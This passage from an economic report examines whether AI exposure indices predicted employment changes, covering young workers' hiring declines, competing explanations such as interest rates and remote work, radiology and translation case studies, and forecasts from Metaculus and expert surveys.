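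They also point out that a hiring freeze can look as if it mainly affects young workers even if it affects every age equally. Suppose an occupation has 100 workers of each age from 22 to 65, and for a year employers hire nobody and dismiss nobody. The 25-year-olds turn 26 and no new 22-year-olds arrive, so the group aged 22 to 25 shrinks by a quarter, from 400 to 300. The group aged 35 to 38 stays at 400, because the 100 workers who turn 39 are replaced by 100 who turn 35.

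An age gap alone therefore isn't evidence of an effect from AI. Consistent with this, advertisements for junior and senior positions in exposed occupations fell at about the same rate. Frank and colleagues report that researchers at the New York Fed also found this. The example doesn't explain why hiring slowed more in exposed occupations, which Iscenko and Curto Millet attribute to interest rates. They argue that information, finance and professional services are especially sensitive to borrowing costs. These industries employ about 38 percent of workers in the most exposed fifth, compared with less than 2 percent in the least exposed fifth.

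### The reply on interest rates and timing

Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026), in *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing*, answered that the jobs most exposed to interest rates are mostly not the ones most exposed to AI. Construction, for example, depends heavily on borrowing but makes little use of chatbots. In the August revision, adjusting for each occupation's sensitivity to interest rates narrowed the gap for young workers only from 17.9 to 17.8 points. However, the sensitivity measure is a poor fit for this purpose because it comes from data before 2020 and mostly captures industries that make goods. It may therefore miss how the 2022 rate increases affected software companies and banks.

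Their better argument is that the decline continued after the pandemic boom had reversed and interest rates had begun to fall. Young workers' employment in the most exposed jobs, relative to the least exposed jobs, rose about 13 points above its 2018–2019 level by mid-2020 and has since fallen about 30. The first 13 points of the fall, complete by around November 2022, only reversed the boom. The other 17 took relative employment below its 2018–2019 level. If the boom had simply ended, the fall would have stopped at that level, and an effect of interest rates should have eased once rates began to fall. Instead, the gap kept widening until June 2026.

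They also conceded that, after adjusting for changes in each firm's total employment, the decline in the most exposed jobs became noticeable only in 2024. They now attribute at least part of the earlier decline to causes other than AI. The later timing makes the AI explanation more believable, since employers had had time to start using the tools by 2024, but the 2023 drop that made the original charts so striking is therefore weak evidence of AI's effect.

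For comparison, Meng and Chen applied the same exposure ratings to the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009 and the years just after them.

| Period | Young workers' relative decline in exposed industries |
|---|---|
| 2001 recession and aftermath | 15% |
| 2007–2009 recession and aftermath | 18% |
| 2022 to late 2025 | 16% |

Generative AI cannot explain the first two slumps. Young people in these industries evidently lose ground when hiring is weak, whatever the cause. Unlike those slumps, the latest decline came without a recession, and it was well outside the usual range for periods without one. Exposed industries also cut older workers in the earlier slumps, but this time older workers' employment held steady or rose slightly.

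In the US, hiring and departures both fell for workers of all ages after 2022. In June 2026, Torsten Slok of the investment firm Apollo Global Management still blamed this "low-hire, low-fire" market for young people's difficulties, according to Fortune (2026). Such a market hurts the young most because people with jobs keep them while people without jobs struggle to get hired.

### Remote work

Jobs that are more exposed to AI also tend to be easier to do from home. Lambert and Schindler (2026), in *The Broken Ladder*, found a rank correlation of 0.77 between occupations' exposure to AI and their exposure to remote work. Software developers and management consultants are near the top of both rankings, and electricians and janitors are near the bottom. A study that measures only one type of exposure could easily attribute the other's effect to it.

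Lambert and Schindler used records of 243 million new hires from online résumés and 407 million job advertisements in the US, the UK, Canada and Australia. When they analyzed exposure to AI and exposure to remote work separately, a difference of two standard deviations in either was associated with a fall of about 5 percentage points in the share of new hires who were junior by 2025. They then put both into one regression to estimate the effect of each while holding the other constant. The effect of remote work remained, while the effect of AI shrank sharply and was often indistinguishable from zero.

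Remote work could plausibly have this effect, because new employees are harder to supervise and train at a distance. In one study that Lambert and Schindler cite, engineers who sat near their colleagues received 18 percent more feedback, and the youngest gained the most from it. Lambert and Schindler also looked at actual remote work instead of exposure to it, and found that firms and regions that had advertised remote jobs in 2021 and 2022 later hired relatively fewer junior workers than similar ones that had not.

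In the ADP data, remote work explains much less. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for Lambert and Schindler's measure of remote work, the gap for young workers fell only from 17.9 points to 15.2. The gap also appeared among jobs that people generally can't do from home. Those with fairly high AI exposure, such as bank teller, receptionist and file clerk, are the hardest to explain by remote work. Brynjolfsson and colleagues then copied Lambert and Schindler's method as closely as they could, and AI exposure still predicted a fall in the share of young hires.

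The two studies probably disagree because one team used payrolls and workers' ages, while the other used online profiles and the seniority of the position. A 30-year-old who starts in a junior role counts as a junior hire in the second study but not in the first. Lambert and Schindler do not claim to have ruled out an effect of AI. Their results cover only the balance between junior and senior hiring up to 2025.

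Remote work and AI may also have had a combined effect. In Forked Lightning's *Remote work containerized the office, paving the way for AI*, the economist David Deming argues that the pandemic broke junior office jobs into separate, routine tasks that a machine could read. If he is right, a regression that estimates separate effects for remote work and AI is dividing up an effect that required both.

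The evidence so far supports a decline in hiring for young people in exposed white-collar jobs. AI has plausibly contributed to it since about 2024, but no study has measured by how much. The Danish results and the earlier recessions are good reasons to think AI's contribution is well below the full 19 percent.

### How well exposure predicted the outcome

A forecaster in early 2023 could have correctly predicted which workers would struggle without knowing the cause. The ADP figures show how much exposure and age would each have helped with that prediction.

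| Information used | Groups compared | Difference in employment growth, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Exposure only | Most exposed fifth and all workers | 2 points |
| Age only | Ages 22–25 and ages 35–40 | 13 points |
| Exposure and age | Ages 22–25 in the two most exposed fifths and in the other three | 21 points |

The rows compare groups of different sizes, so only large differences mean much. Exposure alone was a weak predictor of whether employment grew or fell, and age alone was a better one. Among early-career workers, though, the β ranking was informative. Their employment grew in about 60 percent of the least exposed occupations but in only about 30 percent of the most exposed ones.

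No exposure index could by itself have forecast the effects by both occupation and age, because the indices don't account for age. They score the tasks O*NET lists for each occupation, so a software developer gets the same score at 23 as at 50. Predicting which of the two would fare worse also requires information about which tasks employers give to beginners, and whether employers reduce staff by dismissing people or by not hiring them.

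Whether AI replaces or assists workers also tracked employment outcomes more closely than exposure did, but it was much harder to know in advance. The β ratings give a task the same score whether AI takes it over or helps someone do it faster, and Anthropic published its first data on the difference more than two years after ChatGPT's release. Meng and Chen's CPS estimates point in the same direction but are too imprecise to confirm the ADP result.

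The ranking also needs to predict better than a naive model. Young people did about as badly in the same industries after the recessions of 2001 and 2007–2009. A forecaster could have picked out largely the same people without knowing anything about language models, just by expecting young office workers to do badly when hiring slowed.

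## Why high exposure has rarely become job loss

Exposure indices measure only whether a machine can do a task, which is not enough to eliminate a job. The machine also has to work reliably and cost less than the worker, and employers have to adopt it and reorganize the work so that they need fewer people. Even then, employment may not fall if lower prices lead customers to buy more or if workers take on new tasks.

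### Reliability and cost

Most jobs involve a series of steps, so small error rates add up. If an AI system gets each step right 95 percent of the time and its errors are independent, it will complete ten steps without a mistake only about 60 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step, that rises to about 90 percent. An employer who can't accept the remaining failures has to pay someone who knows the job to check the work.

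Until recently, AI agents failed at nearly all complete projects. In October 2025, Mazeika and colleagues published the Remote Labor Index, which tests agents on real freelance work. *AI Exposure Scores* reports that the best agent then produced acceptable results on 2.5 percent of the projects. In November 2026, Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* reported that Claude Fable 5.2 had reached 41.3 percent. Most of the employment data since ChatGPT therefore come from a time when AI could rarely finish a whole project unaided.

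Whether automating a task is worth the cost depends on how much of the job a machine would take over. In *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?*, Imas imagines a firm that must spend $10 million to automate one task. Suppose 1,000 people do the job for $60,000 a year each. If this is the last task that still needs a person, the firm saves the whole $60 million annual wage bill and recovers its money in two months. If it is one of 20 equal tasks, the firm saves at most $3 million a year and takes more than three years to recover its money.

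Imas concludes that jobs with few tasks are at greater risk than their exposure scores suggest. By this reasoning, long-haul truck drivers, who mostly drive, would be at greater risk than management consultants, who combine research, analysis and dealing with clients. Employment figures don't yet support this. Trucking jobs grew faster than BLS projected through 2024, although driverless trucks were operating on few routes.

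A chatbot costs far less than a driverless truck, so the price of the technology is unlikely to protect office workers from job loss. Connecting AI to a company's systems and checking its output probably cost more than the chatbot itself.

### How many firms and workers use AI

A quarter of US businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). More than 60 percent of computing and publishing firms do. Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026) found that 53 percent of US employees used AI at work at least a few times a year, but only 16 percent used it daily.

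These adoption rates can explain much of the delay in job loss across the economy as a whole. Suppose AI cut an exposed occupation by 20 percent at firms that use it and had no effect elsewhere. If those firms employed a quarter of its workers, the total loss would be 5 percent. If they employed 60 percent, the loss would be 12 percent, which would be hard to miss. Low adoption is therefore a weak explanation for the delay in software and publishing, unless most firms there use AI only lightly.

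Some evidence suggests that limited adoption helps explain why high exposure has rarely become job loss. McKinsey's *The state of AI in 2026* (August 2026) found that only 37 percent of companies reported any effect of AI on operating profit, the same share as before. Anthropic also observed far less AI use in computer and mathematical jobs than was theoretically possible. But limited adoption can't be the whole explanation, because Danish researchers found no measurable effect on earnings even in workplaces where nearly everyone used chatbots.

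### Reorganizing the work

Individual workers can get faster without their employer changing anything else. In the field experiments that del Rio-Chanona and colleagues reviewed, AI raised productivity by 15 to 30 percent, but traditional companies often changed their organization very little.

One reason is that the time AI saves depends on the order of the tasks in a job. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a data scientist who defines a question, finds data, analyzes it, drafts a report and presents the findings. If AI can do the three middle steps, the data scientist can request a report and check only the final draft. If AI can't do the analysis, the data scientist has to do it between the two AI steps, and saves less time. AI can therefore save very different amounts of time in two jobs with the same share of exposed tasks.

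Demirer and colleagues tested this by combining β ratings and data on Claude use with the order of tasks in each workflow. People used AI for consecutive steps far more often than expected by chance, and they were more likely to use it for a step when they also used it for the neighboring ones. Among workflows with the same share of exposed steps, those whose exposed steps were scattered had less AI use. A language model ordered the tasks for most occupations, but the results were similar for business processes that practitioners had ordered. This is good evidence about where people use AI, but it doesn't show what happens to their jobs.

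### The O-ring argument

Exposure scores add up tasks as if each contributed separately to the job. In *O-Ring Automation*, Gans and Goldfarb (2026) instead assume that the qualities of the tasks multiply, so one badly done task reduces the value of the rest. The name refers to the O-ring, a seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger.

In their model, as Imas explains it, a worker divides h hours equally among n tasks, and the quality of each task is a × h/n, where a is the worker's productivity. If machines take over k of the tasks at quality θ, the worker can spend all h hours on the other n − k. Output is then

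θᵏ × (a × h/(n − k))ⁿ⁻ᵏ.

In a simple example, a worker with a productivity of 1 divides eight hours equally among four tasks. Each task gets two hours and has a quality of 2, and output is the product of the four qualities, 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16. If a machine does two of the tasks just as well, the worker can spend four hours on each of the others, and output rises to 2 × 2 × 4 × 4 = 64. If the machine's quality were only 1, half the worker's original quality, output would still be 16. An exposure index would rate half of this job as automatable, although a machine that matches the worker's quality on those tasks makes the worker more productive.

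Gans and Goldfarb predict that exposure indices will overstate displacement in jobs like this. They also predict that pay can rise when machines take over some of the tasks, and that firms will often automate several tasks at once. In *The Last Ten Per Cent*, Gans (2026) gives the example of a lawyer who no longer reviews documents and can put more care into strategy.

Demirer and colleagues' results support the model's assumption that tasks depend on one another, but not its prediction about pay. Under the model, firms could still cut jobs, because they may need fewer people when each one produces more. The protection against job loss also ends once a machine can do the last remaining task.

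### Exposure in a few tasks or in all of them

Suppose AI takes over 30 percent of every task in one job, and three of the ten tasks in another job completely. Average exposure is 30 percent in both, but workers in the second job can move their time to the seven tasks that AI doesn't touch. *Artificial Intelligence and the Labor Market* (Hampole, Papanikolaou and colleagues, 2025) predicts that average exposure reduces demand for an occupation, while concentration of that exposure in a few tasks offsets part of the loss.

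They tested this more directly than anyone has yet tested Gans and Goldfarb's argument. Using résumés from 2010 to 2023, they identified what each firm's AI specialists had built and matched it to the tasks of the firm's other employees. Because firms don't adopt AI at random, they compared firms whose usual recruiting universities had started to produce many AI graduates with firms whose universities had not. An increase of one standard deviation in the average exposure of an occupation's tasks cut its share of a firm's jobs by about 14.5 percent over five years. An increase of one standard deviation in the concentration of that exposure in a few tasks raised the share by about 7.5 percent.

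Exposure reduced demand for the affected jobs within firms, which supports the basic idea of the indices. But firms that adopted AI also grew faster, which more than made up for the relative losses in highly paid, exposed jobs. The worst-hit groups, in business, finance and engineering, lost nearly 2 percent of their share of employment over five years. The data mostly predate generative AI, and a chatbot that helps with most of a job's tasks would spread exposure more evenly across them than older tools did. Liu, Papanikolaou and colleagues (2025) contrast a tool that only files expense reports with the automatic telephone exchange, which took over the operator's whole job and sharply reduced demand for operators.

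### The expertise that remains

The effect of automation on a job depends on whether the automated tasks are the easy ones or the hard ones, as well as on how many there are. Autor and Thompson argue in *Expertise* (2025) that automating the easy tasks leaves work that requires more expertise, so fewer people qualify, pay rises and employment falls. If the hard tasks are automated instead, they argue, more people can do the job, so pay falls and employment rises.

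Their main example compares two routine office jobs that computers changed between 1980 and 2018.

| Occupation | Employment, 1980 | Employment, 2018 | Hourly pay, 1980 | Hourly pay, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bookkeeping and accounting clerks | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | $13.07 | $18.17 |
| Stock and inventory clerks | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | $14.30 | $12.43 |

Computers took over basic bookkeeping from accounting clerks, leaving them with problems that needed judgment, but took over the more skilled work of inventory clerks, leaving them with counting and stocking. Autor and Thompson found the same pattern across 303 occupations, measuring the expertise a task requires by how rare and specialized the words in its description are. They also found that occupations that lost tasks tended to shrink, so the number of tasks matters too. They acknowledge that the number of accounting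 clerks may instead have fallen simply because each clerk could do more and customers didn't need that much more accounting.

In an early test of the idea on generative AI, Klein Teeselink and Carey analyzed hundreds of millions of job advertisements in 39 countries (King's College London, *Study identifies key elements which determine impact of AI on jobs*, 2026). Advertisements fell by 6.1 percent on average in occupations with many exposed tasks. Pay fell in jobs where AI could do the expert tasks, such as junior software engineering, and rose in jobs where it could do the routine ones.

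If this is right, job counts may miss much of AI's effect. Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín (2026), in *The Wage Effects of Generative AI*, found that pay in highly exposed jobs was 4.9 percent lower than the trend in less exposed jobs would imply, with no detectable change in employment. In a separate dataset, starting pay fell by more than 10 percent. ADP payroll records show no such gap in base pay, so the size of the wage effect is still uncertain.

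### When customers buy more

If AI doubles a worker's speed on half of the work, each unit of output takes 0.5 + 0.5/2 = 0.75 as much labor as before. Productivity rises by a third, slightly above the range in the field experiments. If the price falls in proportion to the labor needed, it also drops to 0.75 of its old level.

What happens to employment depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how strongly customers respond to a change in price. With a constant elasticity ε, they buy 0.75^(−ε) times as much. Employment is the labor per unit multiplied by the number of units:

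0.75 × 0.75^(−ε) = 0.75^(1 − ε).

Assuming that the price falls by the same percentage as wage costs is generous, because wages are only part of what most products cost. If wages make up half of the price and other costs stay the same, a 25 percent fall in wage costs lowers the price by 12.5 percent.

| Elasticity | Employment if the price falls 25% | Employment if the price falls 12.5% |
|---|---|---|
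| 0.5 | −13% | −20% |
| 1 | No change | −14% |
| 1.5 | +15% | −8% |

In the second case, employment would grow only if the elasticity exceeded about 2.2. The same applies if a firm keeps part of the savings as profit instead of lowering its price. An exposure index gives all six cases in the table the same score.

Hampole and colleagues found that firms using AI hired more people, which is some evidence that demand can offset job losses. But a firm can also grow by taking customers from competitors, which creates no extra jobs across the industry. To predict employment from exposure, a forecaster would need the elasticity of demand for each occupation's product, which O*NET doesn't include.

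### New tasks

New kinds of work can also replace the work that machines take over. MIT Stone Center's *What makes new work different from more work?* describes research by Autor and colleagues, who found that new kinds of work in the United States after the Second World War created demand for scarce expertise and paid a premium for it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that demand for AI-related work grew on online freelance platforms while demand for writing and translation fell.

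Exposure indices can't count tasks that don't exist yet, and they miss some existing ones. *AI Exposure Scores* points out that O*NET has no separate category for the people who prepare and label data for AI systems. But new tasks don't necessarily help the people who lost the old ones. A translator who loses clients, for example, may not be able to get a job training language models.

### Radiologists

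Geoffrey Hinton made the best-known forecast about a single occupation in 2016. Inside Story quotes him as saying that "people should stop training radiologists now" because AI would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten. Gans, who was there, separates Hinton's prediction about the technology from his advice about training. In 2025 Hinton said he had been talking only about image analysis.

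The number of active US radiologists has grown by about 10 percent over the past ten years, the economist Christoph Herpfer told Fortune (2026). Total US employment grew faster between 2014 and 2024. But headcounts understate demand for doctors because they take years to train. Herpfer describes a "huge shortage", and Fortune reported average pay of $571,000 in 2025. Following the advice to stop training radiologists would have made the shortage worse.

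Reliability was a bigger obstacle than adoption in radiology. The US Food and Drug Administration has approved more than 870 radiology AI tools, by Imas's count. In a 2024 survey by the American College of Radiology, 70 percent of radiologists viewed AI tools positively, but only 46 percent found them as accurate overall as they had expected, according to Issue Number One's *AI promised productivity gains for radiologists* (2026). One radiologist complained that the tools add work and decisions. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine, in *AI won't replace radiologists but will change their jobs*, that even a system that is more accurate on average makes some mistakes that people would not, so someone has to judge each result.

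Radiologists also consult with other doctors and combine findings into a diagnosis, which fits the O-ring argument. Demand for health care has grown too. *Geoffrey Hinton said to stop training radiologists* (O'Donnell and Jones, 2026) reports that the San Francisco Bay Area is short 600 imaging technologists. Technologists operate the scanners but don't interpret the scans, so the shortage is evidence of demand for imaging, not of what AI can do.

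### Translators

US employment of interpreters and translators, by contrast, fell by 9 percent from 2019 to 2024, after strong growth up to 2018. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues report a much steeper decline on freelance platforms, where demand for easily replaced skills such as writing and translation fell by 20 to 50 percent. *Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) also cites large drops in freelance postings for writing and coding.

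A likely reason for the difference is that freelance clients buy individual translations rather than employ a translator. Silicon Continent's *The task is not the job* argues that AI's effect on a job depends on how easily a task can be split off from the rest of it. On a freelance platform, the client has already split off the task. The client can try a machine on the next document without dismissing anyone or reorganizing a department, and can accept a few clumsy sentences in a product manual. The official figures also include interpreters, who work live in places such as courts and hospitals, so the figures probably understate the decline among people who translate text.

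If a machine does the entire translation, extra demand creates no work for translators. People may well have far more text translated now that it costs almost nothing, but the lower price doesn't protect translators in the way the elasticity example might suggest.

The pandemic may explain some of the fall in translators' employment. Even so, AI's unreliability, its cost and slow adoption no longer protect translators in much written work, and employers had to reorganize little to use it. In radiology, AI's limited reliability and the other parts of the job still protect radiologists. Both occupations include work that AI does well, so an exposure score based only on that work would not have distinguished them.

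### Delayed or absent

The history of translation also supports the view that the indices correctly point to job loss, but well before it happens. Translators' employment grew by half over a decade in which free machine translation was always available, so anyone who checked in 2018 would have concluded that exposure was harmless.

There are good theoretical reasons to expect such delays. In Demirer and colleagues' model, better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for a firm to automate a whole sequence of steps, and then the firm reorganizes abruptly. *Workflows and Automation* gives another reason, which is that workers may keep doing some tasks a machine could do because the practice makes them better at related tasks. Automating the first few tasks in such a group therefore has little or no effect, while automating the rest has a larger one. A reader of Imas's essay concluded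 from the O-ring argument that workers will become more valuable until a machine can do the last task, and then suddenly lose their jobs.

Machines eventually eliminated the job of telephone operator. *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2021) examines what held back automation at AT&T in the twentieth century.

Some recent evidence also suggests that job loss is delayed. Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that the gap for young workers has kept widening. Dominski and Lee (2025), as described in *AI Exposure Scores*, rated jobs against newer AI systems and found that a 10-point increase in exposure was associated with a fall in employment of 5.6 to 8.5 percentage points. This result needs confirmation because it is hard to reconcile with the payroll data, in which the most exposed jobs have continued to grow.

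The delay argument is strongest for reliability, cost, adoption and reorganization, because these obstacles tend to weaken over time. The Remote Labor Index, for example, rose from 2.5 to 41.3 percent in about a year. Demand and new tasks, however, can keep people employed permanently, as long as some of the work still requires a person. An occupation with elastic demand could therefore have a high exposure score in 2026 and still be growing in 2040.

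If nobody sets a deadline, people can also use the argument that the exposure indices are right but early to excuse any failed forecast. A fair test would state in advance which occupations should shrink, by how much and by when. If the indices are early, losses should appear first where AI can finish the work unaided and firms have reorganized around it, and they should spread from new hires to experienced workers. If exposed occupations keep growing under those conditions, more time will not make the ranking accurate.

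## 2025 to 2026: forecasting platforms and expert panels

Since April 2026, Metaculus has collected numerical forecasts on its Labor Automation Forecasting Hub. They cover total US employment, 15 occupations, pay, working hours and the prospects of new graduates, mostly for 2030 and 2035. Karger and colleagues had already collected numerical forecasts for 2030 and 2050 from economists, AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public. These job forecasts can't be scored for years, but the same kinds of forecasters also predicted how fast AI would improve, and some of those predictions can already be checked.

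### How Metaculus pools forecasts

Forecasters on the Hub assign probabilities across the range of possible answers to questions such as how the number of nurses will change by 2035. After the official count is published, Metaculus scores them by a rule that rewards people for entering what they believe. For occupations, the count comes from a yearly BLS survey, although BLS advises caution in using that survey to measure trends.

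The published figure is a recency-weighted median, in which newer forecasts count for more. Suppose five people forecast changes of −8, −5, −2, 0 and +3 percent, and the higher forecasts are newer, so the weights are 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3. The ordinary median is −2 percent. The weights add up to 10, and their running total passes half of that at the fourth forecast, so the weighted median is 0 percent.

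A median doesn't depend on how extreme the outliers are. If the first person had said −80 instead of −8, the median would still be 0. A few forecasters who expect employment to collapse therefore hardly change the headline number, and readers have to look at the spread of forecasts to see their views.

The five professional forecasters each have a record of at least 75 scored questions and must explain their reasoning. The other participants can compete for a place on the leaderboard and a share of the prizes. Metaculus has set aside $30,000 in prizes for accuracy on the Hub, but it won't award $20,000 of that until 2036.

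### The forecast for all jobs

In the first round, the crowd expected total employment to fall about 3 percent by 2035. The official projection at the time, in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employment Projections* (2025), was 3.1 percent growth from 2024 to 2034. The next edition, *Employment Projections* (2026), projects 3.5 percent growth from 2025 to 2035, from 170.3 million jobs to 176.2 million. The crowd had also become slightly less pessimistic by December 5, 2026, according to Metaculus.

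| Year | Crowd's median change from 2025 | Middle half of the pooled forecast | Median if AI stops improving |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 0% | −2.3% to +1.8% | – |
| 2030 | −0.9% | −6.2% to +3.2% | +0.9% |
| 2035 | −2.2% | −11.3% to +4.5% | +0.7% |

The Hub also lists a "Median overall employment forecast" of +1 percent for 2027, −0.5 percent for 2030 and −4 percent for 2035. These figures appear beside a first-person rationale and differ from the crowd's medians for all three years, so they are probably the medians of one forecaster's own distribution. Quoting them as the crowd's view could therefore mislead readers. Another professional forecaster expected employment to fall by about 11 percent by 2035.

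The gap between −2.2 and +3.5 percent partly reflects the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) assumption that the economy will be at full employment in the target year. The BLS total is roughly the number of people it expects to want work, minus a normal amount of unemployment, so the method cannot produce a forecast of mass unemployment. If AI made every industry equally more productive, the projection would show more output and the same number of jobs. BLS warns that its methods are unlikely to give reasonable results if technology advances much faster than it has before. Metaculus treats the gap largely as a disagreement about AI, using the BLS projection as a baseline with little or no AI.

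The crowd's answers also suggest that future AI progress explains only about half of the gap. If AI stayed at roughly its 2026 level, the median forecast for 2035 would be 0.7 percent growth, 2.9 points above the main forecast but 2.8 points below BLS. Some of the remaining difference could come from businesses putting existing AI to use, and some may have nothing to do with AI. The split is rough because 61 people answered the main question and only 48 answered the conditional one. Metaculus plans to repeat the comparison with the same professionals answering both questions.

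### The "most exposed" jobs

The most striking claim from the Hub's launch was that the most AI-exposed occupations would shrink 17.2 percent by 2035, while the least exposed would grow 4.6 percent. The Hub's "most vulnerable" group is the three occupations with the lowest forecasts for 2035, and its figure is the average of their medians, not weighted by occupation size. The "least vulnerable" group is the three with the highest forecasts. Because Metaculus chose the groups by their forecasts and not by an exposure index, the chart would look much the same even if exposure had no effect on employment.

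The three occupations with the lowest forecasts are still software developers, financial specialists and services sales representatives, but their average forecast is now a fall of about 9.6 percent, a little over half the original figure. No employment data from the forecast period can explain so large a change in eight months, and AI was improving quickly at the time. The early figure may have come from a small number of forecasts.

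| Occupation | Median change, 2025–35 | Middle half of the pooled forecast | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Software developers | −10.4% | −31.8% to +4.9% | 61 |
| Financial specialists | −9.7% | −26.8% to +3.6% | 48 |
| Services sales representatives | −8.8% | −27.2% to +3.1% | 45 |
| Designers | −7.9% | −25.7% to +6.2% | 50 |
| Laborers and movers | −6.5% | −22.6% to +6.5% | 49 |
| Lawyers and law clerks | −5.2% | −19.0% to +7.8% | 53 |
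| K-12 teachers | −3.3% | −13.1% to +4.3% | 48 |
| Construction workers | −0.7% | −16.3% to +11.6% | 48 |
| Physicians | +4.0% | −5.1% to +13.3% | 50 |
| Engineers | +4.9% | −8.0% to +22.8% | 52 |
| Registered nurses | +11.8% | +1.4% to +28.7% | 56 |

Registered nursing is the only one of the 15 occupations for which the forecast's middle range lies entirely on one side of zero. For each of the others, the crowd gives both growth and decline at least a one in four chance.

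Metaculus points out two occupations where its forecasters disagree with the exposure indices. Teachers rank high on the exposure index it uses, but forecasters expect only a mild decline in employment because they think schools and parents will want a person in the classroom. Warehouse workers, whom the Hub counts among laborers and movers, rank low on exposure because their work is physical, but forecasters expect robots to start replacing them by 2035.

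Both judgments are reasonable, though the second is less of a disagreement than it seems, because the index covers only language models and the crowd could consider any machine. The gap for teachers also depends on the choice of index, since teachers look less exposed in Anthropic's usage data. In both cases the crowd accounted for something the indices leave out, as a good forecaster should, but there is no evidence yet that it adjusted its forecasts by the right amount.

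Software developers will be a much clearer test. BLS projects that employment of developers and software testers together will grow 10 percent from 2025 to 2035, while the crowd's median forecast for developers is a 10 percent fall. Growth of 10 percent is above the crowd's middle range, so the crowd gives growth that high less than a one in four chance. BLS has moved closer to the crowd, though. It previously projected 16 percent growth for developers alone from 2024 to 2034, according to O*NET OnLine. The two categories differ slightly, so the real reduction may be smaller or larger than six points.

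The crowd also expects developers' median hourly pay to rise 9.7 percent by 2035, compared with 3 percent for all employees. Autor and Thompson would predict this combination of fewer jobs and higher pay if AI took over the easier parts of programming and left the expert work to people.

The Hub has separate forecasts for young workers, which no exposure index has. Its median forecast for the unemployment rate among new graduates is 7.9 percent in 2027, 9.5 percent in 2030 and 10.5 percent in 2035. At launch, the forecast for 2035 was 12 percent, about twice new graduates' unemployment rate at the time.

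### Four groups answer the same questions

Between October 2025 and February 2026, Karger and colleagues put the same questions to 69 economists, 52 AI experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average. The researchers gave respondents historical data and asked them to reconsider answers that contradicted each other.

Each respondent forecast the economy as they expected it to be, and then under three scenarios for AI in 2030. In the slow scenario, AI can do half of the freelance software jobs that take an experienced person a day. In the moderate scenario, it can do almost all of the five-day jobs. In the rapid scenario, it outperforms people at most mental and physical tasks, and outperforms all freelance software engineers, customer service agents, paralegals and clerical workers. A capability counts only if AI can do the work as cheaply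 and reliably as a person.

The main measure of employment was labor force participation, the share of adults who are working or looking for work. It was 62.6 percent in January 2025. Karger and colleagues report these median forecasts.

| Group | 2030 | 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 61.0% | 59.1% | 58.3% | 55.0% |
| AI experts | 61.1% | 60.0% | 60.0% | 54.0% |
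| Superforecasters | 62.0% | 59.0% | 58.2% | 54.6% |
| Public | 62.0% | 60.6% | 60.0% | 57.7% |

They also forecast annual economic growth, averaged over the five years up to each date.

| Group | 2030 | 2030 if AI progress is rapid | 2050 | 2050 if AI progress is rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| AI experts | 2.5% | 3.7% | 3.0% | 5.3% |
| Superforecasters | 2.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 4.0% |
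| Public | 2.4% | 3.5% | 2.8% | 4.5% |

The public's forecast for labor force participation in 2030 was only about one percentage point higher than the economists'. The gap grew to 1.7 points for 2050, and to 2.7 points for 2050 with rapid AI progress. This is surprising because in the opinion polls the public was much more pessimistic about jobs than AI experts were.

The two results may be compatible. Someone who forecast a drop from 62.6 to 62 percent could also have told a pollster that they expected fewer jobs. The respondents also had data and a working day to think about it, unlike people answering a poll. The public's medians for participation come from only 226 of the 401 people, after the researchers dropped some inconsistent answers.

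Karger and colleagues summarize the economists' rapid scenario as about 10 million lost jobs by 2050. They took the 7-point fall in labor force participation that economists expect with rapid progress, from 62 to 55 percent, and subtracted the 2.8-point fall expected with slow progress. The remaining 4.2 points of about 270 million adults come to roughly 11 million people, which they rounded down. "Lost jobs" is a loose description because the fall in participation includes people who have stopped looking for work, and in a much richer economy some of them might have stopped by choice.

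The participation rate also doesn't capture job losses among people who keep looking for work. Economists expected an unemployment rate of 5 percent in 2030, or 6 percent with rapid progress. Combined with the participation forecasts, these rates imply that about 58.0 percent of adults would have work in the first case and 55.6 percent in the second, a difference of roughly 6.5 million people. This calculation is approximate because it combines medians from separate questions.

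Economists' forecasts for individual occupations fit the exposure indices less well. Each economist ranked ten of 43 occupational groups by expected growth to 2030. Most expected growth for care workers and health professionals, and declines for clerks, assemblers and machine operators. They were more pessimistic about blue-collar jobs than white-collar ones, even though language models help mainly with white-collar work. Karger and colleagues found no relationship between the economists' forecasts and the β score. The ranking hardly changed when the economists assumed rapid AI progress. They may have been extending old trends, a method that has often been hard to beat, or they may have expected demand and new tasks to protect office workers.

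Surveys that ask economists only about the direction of AI's effect on jobs find them divided. Chicago Booth's *Even Economists Aren’t Sure What AI Will Do to the Job Market* (2026) describes a May poll that found the experts "rather unsure". The Indeed Hiring Lab reports a survey of more than 100 economists and labor market experts in which 52 percent expected AI to be at least a mild drag on employment over the next year and 35 percent expected a net gain. As with Pew's question about total jobs, later employment figures won't show who was right.

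### Executives' forecasts

The most alarming forecasts have come from company leaders. Karger and colleagues quote Jamie Dimon of the bank JPMorgan Chase, who said that AI "will eliminate jobs", and Sam Altman of OpenAI, who expects "whole classes of jobs" to disappear. Neither statement includes a number or a date, so neither can be checked against what happened. Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave both in 2025 when he suggested that AI could push unemployment to between 10 and 20 percent within five years.

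Unemployment of 10 to 20 percent would put 17 to 34 million people out of work in a labor force of about 170 million. The economists in the survey expected 6 percent unemployment in 2030 even if AI surpassed people at most tasks, and AI experts expected 8 percent in 2050 under the same condition. So the disagreement is mainly about how very capable AI would affect employment, and only partly about whether such AI will exist.

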